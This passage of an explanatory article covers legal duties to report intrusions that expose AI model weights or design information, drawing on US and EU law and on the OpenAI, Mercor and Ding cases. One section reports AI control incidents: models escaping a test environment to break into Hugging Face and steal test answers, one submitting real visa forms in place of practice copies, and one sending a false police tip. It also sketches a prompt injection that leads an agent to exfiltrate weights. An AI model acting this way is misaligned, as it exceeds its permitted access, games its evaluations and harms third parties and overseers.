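# Duties to disclose intrusions that expose AI model weights or design information

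## What intruders can take from an AI developer, and what a duty to disclose consists of

Companies that develop AI models hold several kinds of information that an intruder might want. Some of it is personal data about customers, and in the United States and the European Union a company that loses such data usually has to tell a regulator, the people affected, or both. The rest is the files that make a model run and the knowledge of how to build one. Most laws do not require a report if an intruder takes only these, unless the theft also affects investors or involves physical harm. One early example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which lost information about its models to an intruder in early 2023 and told neither the public nor the authorities.

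### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI

The New York Times reported the intrusion at OpenAI in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. Two unnamed people familiar with the incident told the Times that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

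OpenAI executives told staff about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency either. They took the hacker to be a private individual and knew of no link to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security. Some employees were less sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at the company, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

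Most of this account comes from the two anonymous people. An OpenAI spokesperson supported part of it, telling Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, that the company had informed its board and employees and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". The New York Times article does not allege that the company's silence broke any law.

Neither reason for the silence had to do with the value of what the hacker took. Whether customer data was taken has no bearing on whether a rival could use the stolen discussions. The executives based their judgement about national security on their own conclusion about who the hacker was, which no law enforcement agency had the chance to check.

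### Weights and design information

A model's weights are the numbers, or parameters, that it learns from its training data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, uses the term for all of these parameters, as is usual. The weights are the end product of nearly everything a developer spends money on. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

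For all that, the weights are a file, and one can work out its size. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about 2 terabytes.

Copying a two-terabyte file of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a thief a little under four and a half hours. At a tenth of that speed, which might attract less attention, it would take nearly two days. RAND says the size of the file helps defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a small one. It also recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world.

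To use stolen weights, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Once the model runs on the thief's machines, the developer can no longer see what people ask it, refuse a request or close an account. The developer also cannot get the file back. RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports RAND cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

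Design information is knowledge of how a model is built, including its architecture, training methods, source code and research notes, but not its weights. Much of it may qualify as a trade secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the core of this information, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these techniques are part of the initial training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others are applied afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. Still others make a finished model faster or cheaper to run. The report's definition of insights excludes raw datasets but includes methods for selecting and cleaning data. The distinction can blur in practice,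 because a dataset commissioned for a particular purpose may reveal the method behind it.

Design information is far harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep the weights on a few closely watched machines, but design information is spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of many employees. A page of notes takes up perhaps five kilobytes, so the 2-terabyte file above is about 400 million times as large, and an alarm that would detect the theft of the weights would miss the theft of the page. Experts at a workshop that RAND held in May 2025 said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Participants in the study also rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states. Even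 a well-drafted duty to report intrusions would therefore miss much of what leaks.

Weights and design information also differ in their value to a thief. A thief who takes weights can immediately run and adapt the model without doing any research, but has only that one model, which will become outdated. Design information doesn't include a model, but according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues it gives the thief the capacity to build frontier AI. That capacity can be useful over several generations of models. For example, someone who had obtained the techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before their publication could have improved every language model they went on to train. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to apply such a method, but one without them could sell it to someone better equipped.

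The rate at which methods improve gives a rough measure of what stolen methods are worth. For language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in one year and 8 in two. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years behind would need eight times the computing power to get the same result, and a complete set of up-to-date methods would close that gap. No single stolen technique would save that much, and some lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently.

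A thief with both the weights and the design information could run the model immediately, without guessing its architecture, and could continue training it with the methods that produced it. The two are not fully separate, because a thief can infer some of the developer's techniques from the weights alone.

People disagree about how much harm any of this would do to the public. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI developer Anthropic, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, and that the idea that it could speed up a malicious actor later on was "really speculative". She was talking about the models of that time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods a developer should keep secret, because spreading some of them widely may do more good than harm. Someone who thinks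 the models are harmless will see little reason for a duty to report their theft beyond the developer's commercial interest. The case for a duty is stronger when the models are more capable and when the thief is more likely to be a state.

Copying a model's behaviour through its public interface is different from both kinds of theft. Anyone with an account can ask a model many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. An observer can also learn something about a model's design from its outputs and response times. The copier may well be breaking the terms of service, but has not entered any system without permission and obtains neither the weights nor the developer's notes. A law triggered by unauthorised access to a computer system would not obviously apply, and the developer might have trouble telling the copier from a customer who uses the model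 heavily.

### The parts of a duty to disclose

Any law that makes a company disclose an intrusion has to settle, expressly or by omission:

- who owes the duty, which may be the developer, the company whose systems the intruder entered, or both
- the trigger, meaning the facts that bring the duty into force, such as access to a system, the loss of a certain kind of information, or actual harm
- the recipient, for instance a regulator, a security agency, investors or the people affected
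- the deadline, and the moment from which it runs
- the content, from a bare notice that something happened to a full technical account
- confidentiality, meaning who besides the recipient may see what the company has written
- the penalty for staying silent, reporting late or reporting falsely

A disclosure law applies only if an intrusion meets its trigger. On the facts that the New York Times reported, the 2023 OpenAI intrusion would not meet a trigger based on the loss of customers' personal data, but it would meet one based on unauthorised access to confidential technical information. A trigger that requires harm is hard to apply to stolen weights, because the harm may come months after the theft, on machines that the developer cannot see, and nobody may ever trace it back to the theft.

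The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when the clock starts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the department heard of it in early October. The delay was short if counted from detection, but the police counted from the tip and complained of roughly two months. The same gap can open after a theft. If a developer takes half a year to discover that someone has copied its weights, a rule that allows three days from discovery is satisfied by a report six months after the theft, so the rule puts no pressure on the developer to look for intrusions.

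The rules on content, confidentiality and penalties conflict with one another. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has a strong reason to disclose little. Some laws address this with a liability limit, a promise that the authorities will not use the report, or will use only part of it, to penalise the company.

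Reporting and public disclosure differ in who receives the notice. A report goes to a public authority, often in confidence. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes incident reporting in similar terms, as a formal notification to a designated government body, and separates it from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Public disclosure is notice that anyone can read, including the thief and other potential intruders. A confidential report can bring in investigators without revealing the weakness publicly, but it does little for customers, investors or competitors with the same flaw in their systems unless the agency passes on a warning. In 2023 OpenAI did neither, and told only its staff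 and board. It could have kept the matter out of the newspapers and still reported it confidentially to the FBI.

### Intrusions and control incidents

In 2026 the word "incident" also began to refer to control incidents, in which an AI system itself breaks the limits its operator has set. Three US agencies defined the term in voluntary guidance published in October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces the definition, which requires the system to take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an intrusion targets a computer system or the information on it.

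For example, one of Anthropic's disclosures from that October concerned an incident in which no one had broken into Anthropic or taken anything from it. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. According to Hoefer, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way across May and August.

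The same event can be both a control incident and an intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking skills got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that nobody had instructed them to. This was a control incident for OpenAI and an intrusion for Hugging Face. Any duty Hugging Face had to report a break-in would not depend on whether the intruder was a person.

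The word "uninstructed" determines how hard cases are classified. Suppose an AI agent inside a developer's network copies a model's weights to an outside server. If it does so because an outsider planted an instruction in a document it read (a prompt injection), the guidance treats the action as instructed, and the event is in substance an intrusion. If no one instructed the agent to do it, the event is a control incident. The weights have left the network in both cases, and in the first hours the developer may not know which kind of event occurred.

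### Four test cases

Four cases make it possible to compare laws that use quite different terms. All four are intrusions by outsiders.

In case 1, an intruder copies the weights of a model that the developer has not yet released. The file contains no customer records, nobody has used the stolen copy as far as anyone knows, and no harm has followed. This is the clearest example of the problem, because the loss may be the most serious a developer can suffer, yet the developer is so far the only victim.

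Case 2 is the OpenAI intrusion without the company's name. An intruder reads an internal forum and obtains design information, but no weights or customer data. The developer may find it hard to say how much it has lost, because the few valuable ideas are scattered through a lot of ordinary conversation, and because the developer still has those ideas after the intruder has read them.

In case 3, the intruder takes weights and customer account records in the same raid. The reason OpenAI's executives gave for not going public would not apply here. The loss of the account records triggers a duty to disclose, and the case tests whether the developer must also mention the weights or can send a truthful notice about names and e-mail addresses that leaves out the larger loss.

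In case 4, the intruder takes the developer's training methods from a contractor that needed to know them to do its work, and the developer's own systems are untouched. A 2026 breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, comes close to this, but the public record does not confirm one important element.

Mercor has confirmed the breach. A hacking group known as TeamPCP planted code designed to steal login credentials in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor told Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry* (2026), the breach worried AI companies because the datasets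 that such contractors make for them, which they keep secret, can show competitors key details of how they train their models. Meta stopped its work with Mercor, and a Meta spokesperson later confirmed this to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI kept its projects going and began to investigate how its proprietary training data might have been exposed.

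It is much less certain what the hackers took. Someone using the name of Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, offered for sale what they said were a database of more than 200 gigabytes, nearly a terabyte of source code and three terabytes of video and other material. If that is true, the haul was about twice the size of the trillion-parameter weights file above, and even a large transfer may not be detected in time. But TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported that Mercor had not confirmed the full scope of any exposed data, and according to WIRED, it was unclear whether the data would meaningfully help a competitor. Case 4 assumes that a developer's training methods were taken from Mercor's systems, but none of these accounts establishes that.

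The notices that did become public are about personal data. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June, Mercor told its contractors that the incident had affected their personal information and offered them credit monitoring. The letter came about three months after the breach and followed an e-mail in April. PYMNTS describes at least seven class actions filed by late April, which allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the claims. As for the AI companies, Mercor said only that it would communicate with its customers directly "as appropriate".

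Case 4 differs from the others because the contractor knows about the intrusion, while the developer knows what the stolen material is worth. If a law puts the duty to disclose on only one of them, the report may leave out what the other knows. The developer also can't report a breach until it hears about it, which may depend on a clause in a private contract. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities among the needs that participants in the NIST workshop identified.

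## Personal-data breach notification, and why it usually misses model theft

Breach notification is the duty to tell regulators or the people affected that someone has compromised personal data. California passed the first US law of this kind in 2002, and other states copied it. According to a September 2026 survey of US disclosure rules by the news outlet CNA, all 50 states now have such a law. Their requirements differ. Congress has passed no general breach notification law, but companies in industries such as healthcare and finance have federal duties. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the rules for all member states.

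### California's list

The California duty applies to anyone who does business in the state and owns or licenses computerised data that includes personal information. It arises when an unauthorised person acquires a resident's unencrypted personal information, or when the business reasonably believes that someone has. Encrypted data counts only if the intruder probably has the key as well. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the statute as the legislature amended it in October 2025. Its definition of personal information is a closed list. A person's name meets the definition if the intruder gets it together with at least one of these items:

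- a Social Security number
- a driver's licence, passport, tax or other government identification number
- a bank account or card number, with any code needed to get into the account
- medical or health insurance information
- biometric data used to confirm who someone is, such as a fingerprint
- data from automatic licence-plate readers
- genetic data

A username or e-mail address also meets the definition if the intruder gets the password or security answer that opens the account. The legislature added biometric data to the list in 2019 and genetic data in 2021, but every item concerns an individual person. The list does not include model weights, source code, research notes, or a name with an e-mail address but no password.

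The business must notify each affected resident within 30 calendar days of discovering the breach or hearing of it. It may take longer if it needs the time to work out the scope of the breach and restore its systems, or if a law enforcement agency decides that notice would impede an investigation. Before the 2025 amendment, the statute did not specify a number of days, and the bill's author complained that people might not hear of a breach for months or even a year.

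A business that has to notify more than 500 residents must also send the state's Attorney General a sample copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. The bill originally counted those 15 days from the discovery of the breach. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025), an analysis of that earlier version, records an industry objection that 15 days is often too short to tell whether a breach has affected more than 500 people.

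The notice must be titled "Notice of Data Breach" and use fixed headings. It must list the types of personal information involved, give the date of the breach if the business can determine it, and describe the incident in general terms. DWT's *California*, a law firm's summary of the statute, lists no harm threshold, so a business must send the notice even if it is confident that the thief will never use the data.

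A business that holds personal information for another company must instead tell the owner of the data immediately after discovering a breach, and the owner then notifies the residents.

### The GDPR's risk test

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, rather than by a list of data types, so a name or an e-mail address is enough. Under Article 4(12), a personal-data breach is a failure of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. In an analysis of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the law firm HSF Kramer notes that this definition includes accidents and does not require a human attacker.

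The level of risk determines who must be told about the breach. Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to report a breach to the data protection authority promptly, and within 72 hours of learning of it if possible. The controller need not report a breach that is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms.

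Article 34, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* (2016), requires the controller to tell the people affected when the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. If contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort, the controller must inform them through a public communication instead, according to the text in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*. The authority can also order a controller that hasn't informed people to do so.

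The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, not when its investigation ends, and the controller may supply missing details later. It must also keep an internal record of every personal-data breach, including those it does not have to report. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, puts the maximum fine for failing to notify at €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The authority can fine the controller separately for inadequate security.

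These rules may soon become narrower. The European Commission has proposed giving controllers 96 hours to report a breach and limiting reports to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states' governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), that position includes the 96 hours and would require a report only where a high risk to people is likely, a threshold that currently applies only to notices to individuals. The change was not yet law at that point. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported on 22 October that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

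### What notification is supposed to achieve

The usual argument for these laws is that people who know about a breach can protect themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's examples are changing passwords, monitoring accounts and freezing credit. Supporters also expect the laws to improve security, because a company that has to notify its customers after every breach risks losing some of them and so has a reason to prevent breaches. A stated aim of the California act that contains the notification law is to encourage businesses to provide reasonable security for personal information.

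Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared how identity theft changed in US states that had adopted a disclosure law and in states that had not yet done so. They used identity thefts that consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, studied 2005 to 2017 and also found a slight reduction.

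So the laws seem to help a little. But the evidence comes from complaints, so it leaves out victims who never complain, and victims often don't know how the thief got their data. It also doesn't show why identity theft fell. Customers may have protected themselves, companies may have improved their security, or both.

This distinction matters a great deal for model theft, because the benefit to individuals mostly disappears. Members of the public can't make stolen weights useless the way they can make a stolen password useless by changing it, and nobody knows in advance whom the thief might harm with the model. A notice would inform the developer's customers but give them hardly any way to act on it.

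The pressure on companies carries over in part to model theft. A developer already has a commercial reason to guard its weights because it would suffer from losing them, whereas when a company leaks Social Security numbers, most of the damage falls on other people. But if a thief uses a stolen model to attack third parties, the developer does not pay for that damage either. Publicity about the theft would then give it a further reason to spend on security, but only if customers, investors or the press find out. A report that stays with an agency would have to improve security in some other way, for example because the agency investigates or can impose a fine.

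### The four cases under both laws

Neither law was written with AI models in mind, and the results for the four test cases depend heavily on what else the intruder took.

| Case | California | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights of an unreleased model | No notice, unless the weights themselves contain listed data | No report, unless the weights themselves are personal data |
| 2. Design information from an internal forum | No notice | Probably a breach to record internally, but not to report |
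| 3. Weights and customer account records | Notice about the records, if they include a listed combination | Report about the records, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| 4. Training methods held by a contractor | No notice about the methods | No report about the methods |

In case 1, a lawyer would normally conclude that there is nothing to notify. Gold (2026), a US cybersecurity lawyer, comes to much the same view in *A new day has dawned*. He observes that a thief who extracts model weights has not accessed anyone's Social Security number or bank details, though the damage to the company may be substantial. He adds that notifying unnecessarily invites alarm and lawsuits, but a regulator may pursue a company that stayed silent if the incident comes out later.

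Case 2 is more complicated in Europe than in California. Posts on an internal forum normally carry their authors' names, and under the GDPR a name attached to a message is personal data. An outsider who reads the forum has therefore caused a personal-data breach, even if he was interested only in the training methods. The breach is unlikely to harm the employees, so the developer could usually rely on the exception in Article 33 and record the breach internally instead of notifying the regulator. That record would cover the exposure of some employees' names and messages, but the GDPR does not require the developer to assess the value of the ideas in them.

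A small change to case 1 shows that the duty depends little on how serious the theft is. Suppose the intruder who copied the weights also copied a file with the usernames and passwords of 501 customers in California. The developer has to notify those customers within 30 days, unless a permitted delay applies, and send the Attorney General a sample copy of the notice within another 15. With 500 customers, it would have to send the notices but not the copy. The customers can remove most of the danger to them in a few minutes by changing their passwords. The thief can keep running the model for as long as he likes, but the developer does not have to tell anyone that the weights were stolen.

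The notice need not mention the weights either. It has to list the types of *personal* information involved and describe the incident in general terms. A statement that an intruder had entered the company's systems and copied usernames and passwords would be true and appear to satisfy the statute. The developer would run a greater legal risk if it assured customers that nothing else important was taken. CNA notes that the FTC can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which might include concealing known security weaknesses.

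In the EU, the controller must report a personal-data breach to an authority that can ask questions. The controller has to describe the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and the measures it has taken. The authority may also examine whether the company's security was adequate, and could well learn in the process that the weights were taken. But its job is to protect the people whose data the company held, and the law gives it no particular reason to treat the loss of a model as more urgent.

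Case 3 also depends on what the account records contain. Names and e-mail addresses alone would not trigger the California statute, but they are personal data under the GDPR, where the duty to notify depends on the risk the breach poses. A breach in November 2025 at Mixpanel, a web analytics supplier, involved almost exactly this kind of record. OpenAI used Mixpanel on the website for its API, the service through which developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

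OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel became aware on 9 November that an attacker had exported a dataset from its systems. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, then shared the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day and began contacting affected users. The dataset may have included names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations, operating systems and browsers, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. It contained no passwords, payment details, government IDs or conversations with the models. On 19 December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, whom it had already notified.

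None of the exposed fields, alone or together, matches an item on California's list. In its statement, OpenAI gave transparency as the reason for the notice and cited no legal duty. Other laws may well have required notice. OpenAI warned users that attackers could use the information for phishing, which is the kind of risk the GDPR is meant to address. The company announced the loss of browser details and e-mail addresses within a day of receiving the dataset, but in 2023 it had told neither the public nor the police that a hacker had read its staff's discussions of model design. The two decisions are more than two years apart, and OpenAI's general policy may have changed in between. Both decisions also fit the rule its executives gave in 2023, that the company tells the public about a breach when customers' information is involved.

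In the Mixpanel breach, as in case 4, the intruder entered a supplier's systems and the developer depended on the supplier to learn of it. When personal information is exposed this way, California law requires the supplier to tell the information's owner immediately. The GDPR likewise requires a company that processes personal data for a controller to notify the controller without undue delay. Neither law has a corresponding rule for training methods. If a contractor loses a developer's methods together with its own workers' identity documents, it has to write to the workers, as Mercor did in 2026, but whether it must tell the developer about the methods depends on their contract.

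### Personal data inside the weights

All of this assumes that a file of weights contains no personal data, which is not always true. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, that include names, addresses and other details about real people. A model sometimes memorises passages and can reproduce them. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by querying it. If a model's weights hold such details, someone who steals the weights has arguably stolen personal data as well, and case 1 becomes a reportable breach even without a customer file.

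The main European authority on the question is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Irish authority requested the opinion, asking whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data or is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. It also asked about the lawfulness of training and using such models. It did not ask about breach notification, so anyone who applies the opinion to model theft has to extend its reasoning.

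The Board declined to give one answer for all models. A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model and an insignificant probability that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and the available technology. By default, authorities should expect a model to need a thorough evaluation before they accept that it is anonymous.

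There is a good case that stolen weights often fail this test. The Board says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, so the developer cannot simply reply that the file consists of numbers. The Board also wants the assessment to cover unintended disclosure of the model and access by unintended third parties, which fairly describes theft.

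A thief with the weights can extract data much more easily than an ordinary user can. Developers often add measures that stop a model from giving out personal details in its answers, but the Board points out that these may do nothing to prevent direct extraction by someone with access to the model itself. A thief can also query the copy as often as he likes.

The developer in case 1 might reasonably have treated its unreleased model as anonymous partly because only employees could use it. According to the Board, an authority may reach a different conclusion about such a model than about a public one, because fewer people have the means to extract personal data from it. Once an outsider has copied the weights, the developer can no longer rely on restricted access. The theft itself may therefore turn a model that passed the anonymity test into one that fails it, in which case the developer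 would have a personal-data breach.

The developer can answer these points if it has the right evidence. It may have removed most personal data before training, or used a technique such as differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single record. It may also have tested the model against known extraction attacks, including attacks by someone who holds the weights. If the evidence shows that even someone with the weights is very unlikely to extract personal data, the model was anonymous before the theft and remains so afterwards. But the developer needs to have this evidence already, because the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate its compliance. The Board adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the test covered.

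Even if the stolen weights count as personal data, the developer can still argue that the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to anyone. Much of what a language model memorises comes from public web pages, which a thief could find far more easily with a search engine. The details are also scattered through billions of parameters and mixed with invented text, so a thief who wanted a list of names and phone numbers would be unlikely to steal a frontier model to get one. This argument seems strong for a model trained mostly on public text, but it is weak for one trained on private conversations or medical records, where a single accurate passage might seriously harm the person it describes.

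Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. Lewis Silkin explains that the Council's text would add a provision on pseudonymised data, which is data with the direct identifiers removed. The provision follows a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A developer might argue that the data in a stolen model is likewise not personal for the thief. But the argument would fail if the thief could make the model print a person's full name and address, and someone able to steal and run a frontier model probably has the skill to try.

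The theft of weights is most likely to be a personal-data breach when the developer trained the model on private information or cannot document its tests. If the model was trained mainly on public text, the developer has a respectable argument that it owes no report, even if the weights are not anonymous. A lawyer advising it within the 72 hours might still recommend reporting, because there is no fine for an unnecessary report. But a developer that reports the theft as a personal-data breach concedes that its model contains personal data, and every later use of the model would then have to comply with the GDPR.

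If the developer did report, it might also have to inform the people concerned, most of whom it could not identify. Article 34 provides for a public communication in that case. A very large theft of sensitive memorised data could therefore lead to a public announcement that someone else had a model's weights. Oddly, the announcement would be addressed to people whose details were in the training data, and it would depend on a high risk to them, not on what the thief could do with the model.

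A similar argument is possible in California but harder to sustain. A memorised name and Social Security number would be a listed combination. They would not count as encrypted merely because the model stores them in its parameters, since the statute defines encryption as the use of a security technology. A developer that lacked contact details for those affected could give substitute notice through its website and statewide media. But the duty to notify would arise only if the developer knew, or reasonably believed, that the intruder had acquired a particular kind of listed data about California residents. Most developers could truthfully say they had no such belief. Gold's assumption that stolen weights expose nobody's identity numbers is likely to prevail in practice until someone shows that a particular stolen model reproduces them.

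The European argument over whether model weights contain personal data may soon matter less. If the higher threshold for reports becomes law, even a developer that accepts its stolen weights contained personal data would have to notify the authority only if the theft was likely to result in a high risk to the people whose data the model had memorised.

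## Trade secrets and investor disclosure

Breach-notification laws protect people whose data a company holds. When someone steals a model, the developer and its investors have the clearest financial interest. Trade-secret law protects the developer and securities law protects the investors, but of the two, only securities law can require a company to announce the theft.

### Rights against the thief

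In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court anyone who misappropriates it. The act amended the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, under which prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In the EU, Directive 2016/943 requires every member state to provide civil remedies and leaves criminal penalties to national law.

The US definition covers almost any business, scientific or technical information in any form, including methods, programs and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The directive's definition is very similar.

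The weights of an unreleased model fit both definitions well. Competitors have no lawful way to get the file, and it would be worth much less to the developer if they all had a copy. Weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download cannot qualify. An unpublished training method can be a trade secret, and so can a record of failed experiments, because it saves a rival from repeating them. But a technique that has appeared in a research paper is no longer secret. Both laws also allow independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a rival that works out the same method by itself has not broken either one.

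To decide whether an owner took "reasonable measures," courts look at what it did in the circumstances, such as limiting access to people who need it, logging file transfers, and requiring staff and contractors to sign confidentiality agreements. Security does not have to be perfect, and a successful theft does not prove that the owner was careless. More valuable information usually calls for stronger measures. A developer that let every employee and contractor copy its weights would struggle to convince a court that it had treated them as a secret.

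An owner who wins in a US court can get an order against further use of the secret, plus damages for its loss and the thief's gain. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the amount of those damages. An individual convicted of trade-secret theft faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 for economic espionage, which is theft that the thief intended or knew would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The directive also provides for court orders and damages.

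None of these laws requires the owner to tell anyone about the theft. A US owner that doesn't sue within three years of the day it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence, only loses its claim. The US act also gives owners a reason to keep quiet, because a court can, in extraordinary cases, order the seizure of property without warning the other side, but only if the applicant has not publicised its request. The directive expressly allows rules that make companies disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest, so a legislature could add a reporting duty.

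### The Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that the theft of AI design information can reach the authorities without a reporting duty. Google hired Ding in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI supercomputing systems. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The jury found that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages, as The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reported. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its networking technology, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. This information concerned the design of machines that train models, and it was taken by an insider rather than an outside intruder.

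Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. According to the March 2024 indictment, he pasted the contents of company files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a further upload in December 2023, and Ding assured an investigator that he had deleted the material. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

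FBI agents searched Ding's home in early January 2024, roughly a week later. The indictment does not say who alerted the FBI, but the timing suggests that Google did. If so, Google acted voluntarily. It had a suspect within reach of the US courts and a good reason to stop him from using the files. A developer whose weights were stolen by an unidentified hacker abroad has much less to gain from a prosecution.

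In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reasoning that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

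On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit, the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and the judge thought this understated how serious the theft was. Under the federal guidelines, the range rises steeply with the victim's financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court attributed little measurable loss to the theft, which did not deprive Google of its designs.

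The US government continued to treat the theft as a national-security matter. In October, it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

Even after a full FBI investigation and an 11-day trial, the evidence did not prove that Ding had meant to help a foreign government. OpenAI's executives had relied on their own judgment to answer a similar question about the person who hacked their company.

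### Whether disclosure can destroy a secret

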